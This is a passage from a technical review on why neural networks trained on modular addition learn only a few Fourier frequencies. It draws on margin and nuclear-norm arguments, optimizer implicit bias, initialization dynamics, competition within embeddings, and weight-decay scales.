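This may explain why McCracken and colleagues saw fewer frequencies when they added an embedding. At p = 59, the smallest of their moduli, the four frequencies 1, 3, 9 and 27 have a worst gap of 0.424, which occurs at the answers two places from the right one. All 29 frequencies together have a worst gap of 1.017. With one-hot inputs, the scores are these gaps, so the full set scores higher. With an embedding, each gap is divided by the square root of the number of frequencies. The scores become 0.424/√4 = 0.212 and 1.017/√29 = 0.189, so the set of four scores higher.

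The transformer also multiplies matrices on the output side, since its scores depend on the product of the hidden layer's output matrix and a final unembedding matrix. If the nuclear norm replaces both squared terms, a wave adds about a^(1/2) to the norm, and the margin is proportional to g/K. This ratio is 0.096 for the five frequencies and 0.018 for all 56, so the advantage of the five grows from a factor of 1.6 to more than 5. The estimate leaves out the attention layer, which has further matrix products.

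### Evidence for the explanation, and what it leaves out

Parkinson and colleagues provide the closest published support. They study a ReLU layer preceded by extra linear layers, and a single extra linear layer is effectively an embedding. They prove that minimizing the L2 penalty on such a network amounts to a nuclear-norm penalty on the combined input weights and a squared penalty on the output weights, which is the form of the penalty above. Their result allows layers of any width, whereas the equivalence of local minima in Kobayashi and colleagues assumes matrices with at least as many rows as columns. An embedding of 59 numbers with 128 values each doesn't meet that assumption because it has 59 rows and 128 columns.

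They also bound the representation cost for any number of layers. Let R₂ be the cost of a function without extra linear layers, and let its index rank be the number of independent input directions along which it varies. With one extra linear layer, the cost R₃ satisfies

R₃ ≤ (index rank)^(1/3) · R₂^(2/3).

For K waves of height a, the index rank is proportional to K and R₂ is proportional to Ka, so the upper bound grows as K · a^(2/3), as in the calculation for modular addition. Parkinson and colleagues also give a lower bound, based on how strongly the function varies in each direction, which is needed to show that using many frequencies requires a large norm. If the K waves vary equally strongly in separate directions, the lower bound grows at the same rate. Both bounds apply to functions on a continuous region, whereas the addition table is a set of separate points, so they support the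 scaling without proving it for this task.

Their experiments suggest that the preference may be weaker in practice. In theory, enough linear layers would give a network the lowest rank that can fit the data. In their experiments with standard training and three to nine layers, no network had a lower rank than the function that generated the data, and many had a higher one.

*Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) argues that modular addition falls outside the regime of neural collapse, the tendency of classifiers, late in training, to place all classes equally far apart. Placing p classes this way takes p − 1 dimensions, the same number that all (p − 1)/2 frequencies span together. The paper argues that in modular addition the benefit of further separation is bounded, while a low-rank arrangement reduces the penalty by more and more. Its analysis leads to a single circle for the embedding, and so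 to one frequency. That cannot be the maximum-margin solution at p = 113, where one frequency scores 0.0015, but a penalty of finite strength can favour fewer frequencies than a vanishing one.

The drop that McCracken and colleagues saw after adding a second hidden layer also roughly fits. A network with two hidden ReLU layers and no embedding has degree 3 too. If each frequency ran through its own part of both layers, the margin would again be proportional to g/√K. But their deeper networks don't have to keep the frequencies separate, and no nuclear-norm result covers two matrices with a ReLU between them.

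The calculation for the embedding has several idealizations:

- All the waves have the same height, and every neuron has only one frequency. If neurons mix frequencies, the nuclear norms of the frequencies no longer simply add up.
- It ignores the harmonics that a ReLU creates. A neuron with input frequency k also produces waves at 2k, 3k and so on, which the output weights could use without any extra cost in the embedding. This would probably strengthen the preference for few input frequencies.
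- It treats the network as if it had no attention layer.
- It compares maximum margins on the complete table, but training may not reach the maximum, and most of the networks with few frequencies saw only part of the table.

An embedding also changes the training dynamics as well as the penalty, and the experiment of McCracken and colleagues cannot separate the two.

A more direct test would penalize the nuclear norm of the input weights in a one-hot network without an embedding. *Spectral Weight Decay* (2026) describes a suitable method, which replaces the squared penalty of ordinary weight decay with the nuclear norm of each weight matrix and shrinks the singular values directly after each training step. Its experiments are on language models with 124 to 500 million parameters, where the method made the trained weights easier to compress to low rank. In modular addition, the norm explanation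 predicts that this penalty would reduce the number of frequencies even without an embedding. If the number stayed near half the modulus, that would be evidence against the explanation.

### Optimizers and their norms

So far the L2 norm has come from an explicit penalty. An optimizer can also introduce its own norm through the way it turns gradients into steps. Most of the networks with few frequencies were trained with Adam or AdamW instead of plain gradient descent.

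Gronich and Vardi connect three families of optimizers, run without weight decay, to three norms. Gradient descent with momentum leads to KKT points of the L2 margin problem. Adam divides each weight's average gradient by a running estimate of that gradient's size, so all weights move at similar speeds. It leads to KKT points of the margin problem for the ℓ∞ norm, which is the largest absolute value of any weight. Muon replaces all the singular values of an averaged gradient matrix with 1 before each step. The corresponding norm is the largest singular value of any weight matrix.

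These theorems require a smooth homogeneous network, two classes, a suitably decaying learning rate and weights that converge in direction with a positive margin. The squaring network is smooth and homogeneous, but modular addition has p classes rather than two. For ReLU networks, the theorems need an additional condition, which holds if each hidden unit eventually stays on or stays off for each data point. Gronich and Vardi report that their ReLU runs appear to violate this condition.

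The networks in those runs had one hidden layer and were trained on 2,048 images to tell even from odd handwritten digits, until the loss reached 10⁻⁸. Gradient descent reached the largest L2 margin. Adam and a related method that uses the signs of the gradients reached the largest ℓ∞ margins, and Muon reached the largest margin for its own norm. The pattern held for both ReLU and squared ReLU, so the norms seem to matter beyond the cases the theorems cover.

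Weight decay changes the result for Adam in a way that depends on how it is applied. If the decay is part of the loss, Adam can only converge to a stationary point of the L2-penalized loss. AdamW instead shrinks the weights in a separate step. Xie and Li (2024), in *Implicit Bias of AdamW*, prove that if full-batch AdamW converges, it reaches a KKT point of the problem of minimizing the unpenalized loss while keeping every weight between −1/λ and 1/λ, where λ is the weight decay. The theorem also requires a smooth loss, learning rates that never increase and sum to infinity, and a standard ordering of Adam's two averaging constants.

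If a weight's gradient keeps the same sign, AdamW moves the weight by about the learning rate η at each step, regardless of the gradient's size, and shrinks it by ηλ times its current value. The two changes balance only when the weight's magnitude reaches about 1/λ. Under an L2 penalty, the balance would depend on the gradient's size, so more useful weights would end up larger.

| Training method | Norm in the result | Modular-addition networks trained this way |
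|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent with an L2 penalty | L2 | Morwani and colleagues' ReLU network |
| Adam with an L2 penalty | L2, if training converges | McCracken and colleagues; *Grokking Can Be Steered*; Rangamani |
| AdamW | ℓ∞, as a limit of 1/λ on every weight | Nanda and colleagues; He and colleagues |
| Adam without weight decay | ℓ∞ | – |
| Muon without weight decay | Largest singular value | – |

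The nuclear-norm argument is meant to explain the comparison between networks with and without an embedding. Those networks were trained with Adam and an L2 penalty, and the argument can apply to them if we assume that they converged. It is less clear whether the argument applies to the transformer, which Nanda and colleagues trained using AdamW with weight decay λ = 1 and the full training set at every step. This setup meets two of Xie and Li's conditions, and the relevant constraint would limit the absolute value of every weight to at most 1.

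Under a limit on the largest weight, unlike under an L2 penalty, extra neurons don't increase the norm as long as their weights stay within the limit, so the best network uses every neuron. If a squaring network or a one-hot ReLU network divides N neurons equally among K frequencies, each wave has a height proportional to N/K. The margin is then proportional to N · g, which is largest when the network uses all frequencies. With an embedding, the frequencies must also share a limited number of columns, so using only a few could again be best, but the L2 calculation can't show whether it is.

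The shape of the weights would change too, from cosine waves to patterns such as square waves, which contain several frequencies. In the squaring network, a neuron's average gap depends on the product u(a)v(b)w(a + b), which is linear in each weight. If the only constraint is a limit on the size of each weight, the average gap is therefore largest when every weight is at plus or minus that limit.

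In networks that He and colleagues trained with AdamW, cosines fit the neurons' weights almost perfectly. In the wave solutions compatible with the L2 norm, the gradient of each list of weights is also a wave, so it is nonzero at nearly all the weights below the peak. But under Xie and Li's KKT conditions, any weight strictly inside the limit must have a gradient of zero. Networks made of such waves have therefore not reached the solution that the AdamW theorem describes.

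One possible reason is the stability constant, a small number, usually around 10⁻⁸, that Adam and AdamW add to the denominator to avoid division by zero. Xie and Li leave it out of their analysis, as do Gronich and Vardi, because they consider it usually negligible in practice. But once the gradients are much smaller than the constant, the denominator hardly varies, and AdamW behaves like gradient descent with momentum and an L2 penalty of strength λ times the constant. The transformer's test loss was 2.4 · 10⁻⁷, which suggests that its gradients were very small by the end. Its training may therefore have been closer to the L2 case than one would expect with AdamW.

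Experiments on other networks also suggest that AdamW keeps some of the L2 penalty's effects. Kobayashi and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer with AdamW on a memory task and found that the multiplied matrices became balanced there too, more quickly with stronger decay. The rank of the products fell as the decay increased, as it also did in a language model with 125 million parameters and in an image classifier. They also show that, under simplifying assumptions, AdamW has the same equilibrium points as an L2-penalized loss with a different strength. This seems to conflict with the theorem of Xie and Li, but the two results rest on different assumptions about how the gradients behave near the end of training. The nuclear-norm argument is therefore plausible for the transformer of Nanda and colleagues, but less secure than for the networks trained with an explicit L2 penalty.

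Muon allows a sharper test. Its norm depends only on the largest singular value, so with or without an embedding, adding a frequency doesn't increase the norm if the new singular values are no larger than those already present. For K equal waves, the margin is then proportional to K · g, which is 2.4 for the transformer's five frequencies and 56.5 for all 56. If Muon's norm determines how many frequencies a network learns, a network with an embedding should learn many more with Muon than with Adam and an L2 penalty.

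The nearest existing evidence is from *Grokking Can Be Steered*, where networks needed more frequencies when training rescaled every first-layer neuron's gradient to the same size. Gronich and Vardi prove that optimizing several parts of a network in parallel, each with steps of a fixed size, amounts to using a norm that depends only on the largest part. Rescaling each neuron's gradient should therefore reduce the penalty for spreading weight over many neurons, which is consistent with the increase in frequencies. However, the experiment also included weight decay, and its networks had two hidden layers and bias terms, so it cannot show that the norm caused the increase.

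## How initialization and width select frequencies

Comparing norms shows which finished solution is best, but training may settle a network's frequencies long before the network approaches that solution. Random starting weights contain some of every frequency, and these frequencies grow at different speeds. In a one-hot network, this growth happens almost independently in each neuron, so a wide network ends up with every frequency. If a network ends up with only five, something must link the frequencies of its neurons.

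### How one neuron ends at one frequency

He et al. analysed the squaring network with shared input weights (u = v), trained by gradient flow on the complete table from very small random weights. While the weights are small, all scores are close to zero, so softmax gives every candidate a probability of about 1/p. Each neuron's gradient then depends only on its own weights. The frequencies inside a neuron don't affect each other either, because products of waves with different frequencies average to zero over the complete table.

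Each frequency in each neuron therefore follows its own small set of equations. Let U be the height of its input wave, W the height of its output wave, and D = 2θ_u − θ_w the misalignment of their phases. The misalignment is zero when the phases meet the condition in the maximum-margin theorem. The equations are

- rate of change of U = 2p · U · W · cos D
- rate of change of W = p · U² · cos D
- rate of change of D = −p · (4W + U²/W) · sin D.

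Under the third equation, D moves towards zero from any starting point except exactly 180°. Both waves shrink while D is above 90° and grow once it is below. Taller waves speed up both growth and alignment. The quantity U² · W · sin D stays constant throughout, so a frequency can align only by growing. If both heights start equal, reducing sin D from 1 to 0.001 takes about an eightfold increase in W.

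Growth is faster than exponential because each wave's growth rate rises with the heights. If both heights start at κ, they become infinite in finite time under these equations. The paper doesn't list these times, but solving its equations numerically gives the following values.

| Starting misalignment | 0° | 45° | 90° | 135° | 170° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time until the heights diverge, in units of 1/(pκ) | 0.62 | 0.65 | 0.75 | 1.03 | 1.88 |

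Real weights don't become infinite, since the equations stop applying once the scores are no longer small. But the fastest frequency still grows much larger than the others. In the equations, by the time a perfectly aligned frequency diverges, one that started at 90° has grown only about fourfold.

He and colleagues prove a version of this result for a neuron in which all frequencies start at the same height κ. The frequency with the smallest misalignment then wins. For large p, every rival's output wave is at most ε times as high as the winner's after a time of order

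((c + 1) ln p + ln(1/(1 − ε))) / (pκ),

with a probability of at least about 1 − p^(−c), where c is a positive constant. For small ε the second term is close to zero, so the bound hardly depends on how large a lead the winner must have. That fits the equations, in which the winner's lead becomes unlimited within a finite time.

The assumption of equal heights matters a lot. In the table, a frequency that starts at 45° takes only 4.5% longer than a perfectly aligned one. Since the times are proportional to 1/κ, starting 5% taller more than makes up for this, and starting 21% taller makes up for a misalignment of 90°. Heights in random weights vary by more than that, so the winner is usually one of the tallest frequencies whose misalignment isn't far above 90°. In He and colleagues' experiments, winning frequencies typically started with a comparatively large height and a small misalignment.

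When all frequencies start at exactly equal heights, the top two are also very closely matched. At p = 113, the two best-aligned of 56 random phases are on average about 3° and 6° from alignment. According to the equations, the better-aligned frequency must then grow about 11,000-fold before it is ten times as tall as the other, and the starting weights must be small enough to keep the scores near zero throughout this growth. If both frequencies are aligned and one starts 10% taller, it reaches the same ratio after growing about 70-fold.

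The group-composition paper by He and colleagues covers this second case. Its weight vectors have fixed lengths, so the total across frequencies is constant and one frequency can grow only if others shrink. If all phases are aligned at the start, the frequency with the greatest height comes to dominate, and the others shrink exponentially relative to it. This takes longer when the initial lead is small.

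ReLU units behave similarly, although each neuron also learns some harmonics of its frequency. He et al. calculated that, for large p, the gradient at the rth multiple of a neuron's frequency is at most on the order of 1/r² times the gradient at that frequency. A neuron that starts with a single frequency therefore keeps it as its dominant frequency.

### Early training does not compare sets of frequencies

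When all scores are small, the cross-entropy loss is approximately a constant minus the average gap between the right answer's score and the wrong answers' scores. He and colleagues point out that early training therefore maximizes the average margin, which Morwani and colleagues also used in their proof. The mix of frequencies affects only the smallest gap, which has almost no separate influence on the loss at this stage, so early training gives no advantage to a set of 56 frequencies over a set of five.

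When the modulus is prime, every frequency can contribute equally to the average margin, so modular addition can't show whether neurons would end up at the frequencies that contribute most if contributions differed. In other groups, the counterparts of frequencies are irreducible representations, and those with more dimensions can contribute less to the average margin. If this contribution determined where neurons end up, they should end up mostly at representations with few dimensions.

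He et al. found the opposite for the group of all 24 rearrangements of four objects, where neurons more often ended at higher-dimensional representations. A plausible explanation is that a random weight vector has a larger initial component in these representations, and training amplifies the difference. The result is observed rather than proved, but it suggests that starting weights matter more than the margin a feature could eventually provide.

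Their convergence theorem describes training on the approximated loss over unlimited time, but the bound on how far this differs from training on the real loss covers only a fixed time. Their procedure also freezes the directions once they have settled and then trains only the neurons' output scales, so it leaves out any later stage in which frequencies compete through the loss.

### How many neurons cover every frequency

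Suppose that M neurons each end at one of K frequencies, independently and with equal probability. One neuron misses a given frequency with probability 1 − 1/K, and all of them miss it with probability (1 − 1/K)^M. The expected number of missing frequencies is therefore

K(1 − 1/K)^M.

With 56 frequencies and 512 neurons, the expected number of missing frequencies is about 0.006, so roughly one network in 180 would lack at least one. The table compares this calculation with four trained networks.

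| Network | Frequencies K | Width M | Expected to be missing | Actually missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morwani and colleagues: one hidden ReLU layer | 35 | 500 | 0.00002 | 0 |
| He and colleagues: one hidden ReLU layer | 11 | 512 | Less than 10⁻²⁰ | 0 |
| Nanda and colleagues: transformer | 56 | 512 | 0.006 | 51 |
| Rangamani: recurrent network | 56 | 256 | 0.6 | 48 to 50 |

Independent selection explains the coverage of the first two networks, which have one-hot inputs, without reference to margins, but it can't explain the other two. If the transformer's 433 clustered neurons selected their frequencies independently, the probability that all of them would fall within the same set of five, whichever five those are, would be below 10⁻⁴⁴⁰.

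The same holds at a larger modulus. In McCracken and colleagues' widest networks at modulus 4,999, independent selection would leave about 0.0003 of the 2,499 frequencies missing on average, but these networks also learned only a few. Networks with few frequencies must therefore select them jointly.

The formula counts every neuron equally, so it can be inaccurate for squaring networks. He and colleagues report that these networks often train unstably, because a few neurons with well-aligned starting phases grow much faster and dominate the output while the rest stay small. If ten neurons dominated a network with 56 available frequencies, independent selection would give only about nine different ones, so a wide squaring network can behave like a narrow one. The paper suggests normalized gradient descent, or keeping the weights on a sphere, to reduce the imbalance.

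Later training can evidently correct an early imbalance between frequencies, at least under a norm that doesn't favour concentration, because the squaring network of Morwani and colleagues still came close to the maximum margin.

Width also determines how well the phases cover the circle. In a second set of hand-built networks at p = 23, again with 128 neurons each, He and colleagues kept all 11 frequencies but restricted the phases. When the phases were spread over only a fifth of the circle, the average loss was 4.82, worse than the 3.14 from giving all 23 answers equal probability. The loss was lowest when the phases covered the whole circle. A network with every frequency can therefore fail if it has too few neurons per frequency to cancel the unwanted terms.

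In the first set, which varied the number of frequencies, the loss also depended on which frequencies were used. For networks with eight frequencies, the standard deviation of the loss across all possible choices of eight was more than three times the average loss, so a few bad choices accounted for much of the loss.

These comparisons show which arrangement makes the best use of a fixed number of equal neurons, but not that training will find it. This constraint on the neurons also removes the advantage that using few frequencies can have under the L2 norm.

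### Learning the frequencies one after another

Neurons in a one-hot network stop being independent once some of them are large enough to affect the scores. With squared error, this interaction can improve coverage. Kunin, Marchetti and colleagues (2025), in *Alternating Gradient Flows*, describe training from vanishingly small weights as a repeating cycle:

1. Small neurons, which hardly affect the output, turn towards the direction that best matches the remaining error.
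2. The first to become large joins the active neurons, which together reduce the loss as far as they can.
3. The remaining error changes, and the small neurons turn towards whatever is still missing.

For modular addition, they used squaring units with separate input weights and trained on the complete table. They represented each number a by a fixed list of p values shifted by a places, which is more general than a one-hot vector. The target was the same list shifted by a + b places. The list can contain some frequencies more strongly than others.

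The best direction for a small neuron is three waves of equal amplitude at the strongest remaining frequency. With one-hot inputs, these are exactly the neurons of the maximum-margin theorem. Once a group of at least six neurons has fitted a frequency, that frequency disappears from the error, so the next group fits another one. In this way, 3p neurons are enough to learn all the frequencies without relying on chance to cover them.

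The networks learn stronger frequencies first. Kunin and colleagues derive a lower bound on the waiting time before a frequency is learned. The bound is inversely proportional to the cube of the frequency's strength, so halving the strength makes the bound eight times as long. In an experiment with p = 20 and 18 neurons, they built the input vector from three waves with relative strengths of 4, 2 and 1, and the network learned them in that order. A one-hot vector contains all frequencies equally, so the order must depend on the random starting weights instead.

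Squared error also favors learning every frequency. With one-hot inputs, the theory gives an initial loss of (p − 1)/(2p), and each frequency removes 1/p of loss, however many the network has already learned. At p = 113, a network with five of the 56 frequencies would still have 91% of its initial loss. Under cross-entropy, the benefit of adding a frequency shrinks quickly once every answer is well separated. In the hand-built networks at p = 23, going from eight frequencies to 11 reduced the average loss by only about 3 × 10⁻⁸. A small penalty on the weights could outweigh that reduction.

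The analysis of modular addition simplifies training by assuming that a whole group of neurons becomes active at once. Kunin and colleagues' proof that their cycle matches gradient flow covers only a simpler, diagonal linear network, and the evidence for modular addition comes from simulations.

Tian, in *Composing Global Solutions to Reasoning Tasks via Algebraic Objects in Neural Nets*, also studied squaring units and squared error, and found that training with weight decay favours solutions of low order, meaning those with few hidden units. This is not a preference for few frequencies, because all of Tian's wave solutions use every frequency and differ only in how many neurons they give to each.

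These solutions need four or six neurons per frequency, while a solution that memorizes the table needs p² neurons. Tian builds them by combining partial solutions, each of which meets only some of the conditions for zero loss. About 95% of the solutions that gradient descent found with weight decay matched the constructions. In one example at p = 7, a network with 20 neurons used exactly six for each of the three frequencies. This supports the idea that weight decay removes surplus neurons, but it isn't evidence that weight decay also removes frequencies.

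The four theoretical accounts rest on different assumptions.

| Work | Loss | Width | Starting weights | Predicted frequencies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues, modular addition | Cross-entropy | Large | Much smaller than M^(−1/3), equal heights | One per neuron, set by its starting phases |
| He and colleagues, group composition | Cross-entropy, approximated for small scores | Any for one neuron, large for full coverage | Random directions of fixed length, small output scale | One per neuron, all equally likely |
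| Kunin and colleagues | Squared error | At least 3p | Vanishingly small | All, one after another |
| Tian | Squared error | Four or six neurons per frequency; infinite for independent dynamics | Constructions don't depend on them | All, with few neurons each |

The two cross-entropy analyses predict that the network learns every frequency only if it is wide enough, while the setup of the two squared-error analyses guarantees that it does. All four keep the representation of the input numbers fixed during training, so none applies to a network with a trainable embedding.

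### How a shared embedding ties the neurons together

*Survival of the Fittest Representation* (Ding, Guo et al., 2024) studies how frequencies compete in a trainable embedding. The networks embed a and b as 128-dimensional vectors, concatenate them, and pass the result through two hidden layers of 100 neurons each. They are trained with fairly strong weight decay, at 0.5. The embedding starts with all frequencies at roughly similar strength, but only three to five survive training.

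A frequency's strength in the embedding, called its signal, is the sum of the squared magnitudes of the Fourier coefficients at that frequency across the embedding's columns. Each of ten random starting embeddings was used in 50 trials, which varied the training data and the starting weights of the other layers. The correlation between a frequency's initial signal and the share of trials in which it survived was 0.85.

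To test whether some other property of the embedding explained the correlation, Ding and colleagues changed the initial signal of a single frequency, left the rest of the embedding as it was, and trained the network. The frequency survived in nearly every trial when its signal was much higher than the others, but rarely when it was much lower, so the initial signal has a causal effect on survival.

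But it doesn't fully determine the outcome. In another test, they gave two frequencies large signals and reduced all the others almost to zero. The strongest frequency always survived, and the second survived more often the closer its signal was to that of the strongest. In some networks, frequencies that had started near zero still grew back.

How fast a signal changes in the first few steps also helps predict survival. A linear classifier using the signal and this speed separated surviving from dying frequencies with 83.8% accuracy. This accuracy is hard to judge without knowing what fraction of frequencies survived. If four of 29 survived, for example, predicting that every frequency dies would be right 86% of the time.

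When neurons share an embedding, a change to the embedding that strengthens a frequency for one neuron also strengthens it for every other neuron that uses the same part of the embedding. A frequency that many neurons already use receives gradients from all of them, which can strengthen it further. In a one-hot network, by contrast, changing one neuron's input weights leaves the other neurons unchanged.

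Differences in the shared starting values are too small to reduce the 56 frequencies to five unless training amplifies them. If the embedding has 128 dimensions and independent, normally distributed random entries, the signals at different frequencies vary by only about 9% (one standard deviation). If each of 512 neurons ended at the frequency whose input wave was tallest at initialization, a frequency one standard deviation above average would attract about 1.4 times as many neurons as an average one. Roughly 0.1 of the 56 frequencies would then have no neurons, on average.

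The surviving frequencies also depend on one another. When Ding and colleagues kept only one frequency, the network could not do the task. With two frequencies the loss was still considerable, and with three it was close to zero. They also described how the signals changed over time with linear equations in which some pairs of frequencies helped each other and others competed. The equations for small starting weights treat each frequency independently, so they include neither kind of interaction.

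### Embedding size and the norm explanation

Ding and colleagues found that more frequencies survived when they increased the embedding from 16 to 128 dimensions at a fixed modulus. They compare the dimensions to resources in an ecosystem, where more resources support more species. The increase in surviving frequencies doesn't fit well with an explanation based only on the norm.

Each frequency needs two embedding dimensions, one for its cosine and one for its sine, so even 16 dimensions have room for eight frequencies, more than the three to five that survived at the default size of 128. Dimensions beyond those the frequencies need don't change which solution is best under an L2 penalty of any strength, because the nuclear norm depends only on the combined input weights. If the trained network had reached that solution, the number of frequencies should have levelled off once the embedding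 had room for it.

The norm could still explain why a network with an embedding has fewer frequencies than a one-hot network, but it can't explain the effect of embedding size on its own. Something else would have to determine which solution training reaches, and the starting weights are one candidate. If their entries are normally distributed, the relative spread of the initial signals is 1/√d, where d is the embedding dimension, so it falls from 25% at d = 16 to 9% at d = 128. The frequencies in a larger embedding therefore start closer in strength, and more of them may grow to a useful size before the strongest ones have reduced the loss.

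For p = 59, Ding and colleagues froze a random embedding and trained only the later layers. The test loss was sharply lower when the embedding had more than 59 dimensions than when it had slightly fewer. With at least p dimensions, the later layers can recover a perfect circle for any frequency by taking weighted sums of the random values. A frozen embedding of 128 dimensions therefore makes every frequency available, but its values can't adapt to the frequencies that the neurons already use. If feedback through the embedding reduces the number of frequencies, these networks should use more frequencies than networks with trainable embeddings of the same size.

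An experiment could test the role of the initial spread separately by giving all frequencies exactly the same initial signal in embeddings of different sizes, then training as usual. If larger embeddings still ended with more frequencies, the difference in initial spread could not be the cause.

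## What weight decay and training time change

Random starting weights favour some frequencies over others. A long enough run might still undo that preference, since the theorems on margins describe where training ends. But real runs stop after tens of thousands of steps, and most use a fixed weight decay.

### How slowly the margin grows

*The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues, 2017) shows that gradient descent on linear classifiers without weight decay approaches the largest L2 margin from any starting point. After t steps, the margin can still fall short by an amount of order 1/log t, even though the loss is already down to order 1/t.

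The logarithm comes from the loss. Once every training point is classified correctly, the loss and its gradient both shrink like exp(−q), where q is the smallest gap. So q grows at a rate of about exp(−q), which gives q ≈ log t. The weights are then log t times the maximum-margin solution, plus a remainder that stays bounded for almost every dataset. The remainder includes whatever the network learned early in training, and its share of the total shrinks only as log t grows. Halving that share requires doubling log t, so a run of 40,000 steps would have to continue to 1.6 billion.

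Lyu and Li derived the counterpart for a network of homogeneity degree ν:

- loss: of order 1/(T · (log T)^(2 − 2/ν))
- L2 norm of the weights: of order (log T)^(1/ν)

Here T is the training time, the sum of the learning rates over all steps since the loss fell below the theorem's threshold. For ν = 3, the norm grows like the cube root of log T, so the gaps grow like log T, as in the linear case. The distance to the maximum margin has no matching rate, because such a network may never approach the maximum.

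They also trained a convolutional network on handwritten digits, with a learning rate that rose as the loss fell, and the margin kept growing even when the loss was tiny. The margin, normalized here by the product of the layers' norms, was 0.00006 when the loss reached 10⁻¹⁰, 0.00046 at 10⁻¹²⁰ and 0.00118 at 10⁻⁸⁸¹. For comparison, the test loss of Nanda and colleagues' transformer was 2.4 · 10⁻⁷. The two tasks are very different, but nothing here suggests that a margin has settled by the time the loss looks negligible.

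Nacson, Lee and colleagues (2018) proved in *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* that linear models with an exponential loss approach the maximum margin faster when larger steps compensate for the vanishing gradient. The gap to the maximum margin then shrinks as log t/√t instead of 1/log t. Ignoring constants, that is 0.014 instead of 0.072 after a million steps.

Morwani and colleagues used a simpler schedule for the same reason. At p = 71, their learning rate started at 0.05 and doubled every thousand steps until it reached 51.2 at step 10,000, then stayed there for the remaining 30,000 steps. Summed over all 40,000 steps, the learning rates give a training time of about 1.59 million. A constant rate of 0.05 would have given only 2,000, and reaching the same total at that rate would have taken 32 million steps.

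The run also had a small penalty on the weights, equal to 0.0001 times their squared L2 norm. At that strength, the penalty takes 5,000 units of training time to shrink a weight by a factor of e when no other gradient acts on it. Without the doublings, the experiment would have ended before weight decay had much effect.

### What a fixed penalty prefers

With weight decay, the weight norm stops growing when the decay balances the gradient of the loss. The limit theorem of Wei and colleagues covers only a penalty that shrinks to zero, and Soudry and colleagues note that even for linear models, a penalty that doesn't vanish generally leads to a solution other than the maximum-margin one.

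The size of the weights determines how many wrong answers affect the loss. Suppose the logits of two wrong answers trail the right answer's by 10 and 12. The second wrong answer contributes e⁻², or about 14%, as much to the loss as the first. If the weights grow until the gaps are 100 and 120, it contributes only e⁻²⁰ as much, which is negligible. The weight norm must be very large before the loss depends only on the smallest gap.

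This can change the best number of frequencies. Take the squaring network at p = 7 under the L2 norm, with equally many neurons for each frequency in use. (This calculation and the next argument are this reference's own.) All three frequencies together have the larger normalized margin, with a score of 0.674 against 0.660 for the best pair. But six wrong answers tie in the three-frequency network and only four in the other. To reach a small average loss ℓ, the first needs a gap of ln(6/ℓ) and the second a gap of about ln(4/ℓ). Dividing each gap by its score gives the cube of the norm required, up to a common factor:

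| Average loss | All three frequencies | Best two frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁴ | 16.3 | **16.1** |
| 10⁻⁸ | 30.0 | 30.0 |
| 10⁻¹² | **43.7** | 44.0 |

Any penalty strong enough to keep the loss above about 10⁻⁸ favours two frequencies, although the maximum-margin solution among these networks has three. At p = 113, a fixed penalty increases the advantage that the network with five frequencies already has over the one with 56, because the network with 56 gives all 112 wrong answers the same score. The idealized ReLU network with an embedding has the same scores, so the argument applies to it too.

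Under the L2,3 norm, by contrast, the maximum-margin networks minimize the penalized loss at every penalty strength, unless the penalty is so strong that zero weights do better. A squaring network of L2,3 norm R has an average gap of at most γ*R³ on the complete table. The cross-entropy loss is a convex function of the gaps and treats all wrong answers alike, so for a given average gap it is lowest when all the gaps are equal. The maximum-margin networks have the largest average gap and equal gaps, so they have the lowest loss at every norm. The same reasoning applies to the idealized ReLU network with one-hot inputs under ordinary L2, where the norm fixes the total height of the waves.

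This explains why Morwani and colleagues could come so close to γ* with a fixed penalty. If their penalty was on the squared norm, the network at p = 71 should settle at a gap of about 9.5, which gives the right answer a probability of 99.5%. The normalized margin can already be at its maximum at this gap, even though the gap goes to infinity in the limit theorem.

### Three penalties on different scales

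The weight decay values in these papers are on two different scales, so they can't be compared directly. Morwani and colleagues used a penalty of 0.0001 inside the loss, while Nanda and colleagues set AdamW's weight decay to 1, and He and colleagues set it to 2 in their grokking runs. The table compares the settings in two ways. These comparisons are based on the assumptions that the penalty in the loss multiplies the squared norm, that AdamW's stability constant has its usual value of 10⁻⁸, and that the grokking runs of He and colleagues kept the learning rate of their main experiments.

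| Run | Decay setting | Learning rate | Shrinkage per step | Steady gradient that holds a weight at 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morwani and colleagues, ReLU network | 0.0001, in the loss | 0.05 to 51.2 | 0.001% to 1% | 2 · 10⁻⁵ |
| Nanda and colleagues | 1, AdamW | 0.001 | 0.1% | 1.1 · 10⁻⁹ |
| He and colleagues, grokking | 2, AdamW | 0.0001 | 0.02% | 2.5 · 10⁻⁹ |

By the measure in the last column, the decay of 2 is about 8,000 times weaker than the decay of 0.0001. A very small gradient can hold a weight in place against AdamW's decay, so training can reach a much lower loss.

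Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen (2026), in *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy*, calculated where confidence stops growing. They measure confidence by m, the score of the right answer minus the logarithm of the summed exponentials of the wrong scores. When the loss is small, it is about exp(−m). Gradients shrink in proportion to exp(−m), and once they fall below the stability constant ε, AdamW's decay starts to act like an L2 penalty and can counteract them. This happens at about m = log(1/ε), or 18.4 for the usual ε, which corresponds to a loss of 10⁻⁸. The learning rate cancels out, and the decay strength has only a logarithmic effect.

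Barron and colleagues tested the formula on addition modulo 31 with an optimizer closely related to Adam. With weight decay, m levelled off at log(1/ε) for values of ε many orders of magnitude apart, and without it m kept rising. A loss of 10⁻⁸ is about where the two columns for p = 7 cross, so even at that modulus, AdamW with its usual settings would barely reach the range where the maximum margin determines whether the network uses two frequencies or three.

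### What decay removes during training

He et al. tracked individual frequencies through a grokking run at p = 23, training a network with one hidden ReLU layer on three quarters of the pairs. They divide the run into three stages.

In the first stage, the network memorizes. The loss strengthens every frequency in a neuron, at different speeds, and the norm rises quickly. Because the network's two inputs share their weights, it gives (a, b) and its mirror image (b, a) the same scores. It first fits the training pairs whose mirror images are also in the training set, and at that point its accuracy on the other training pairs is zero. By the end of the stage, it is right on every training pair and on their mirror images in the test set, but not on other test pairs.

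In the second stage, each neuron's leading frequency keeps growing while weight decay prunes the others, and the test loss drops sharply. In the third stage, from about step 10,000, weight decay dominates and slowly brings the test accuracy towards 100%.

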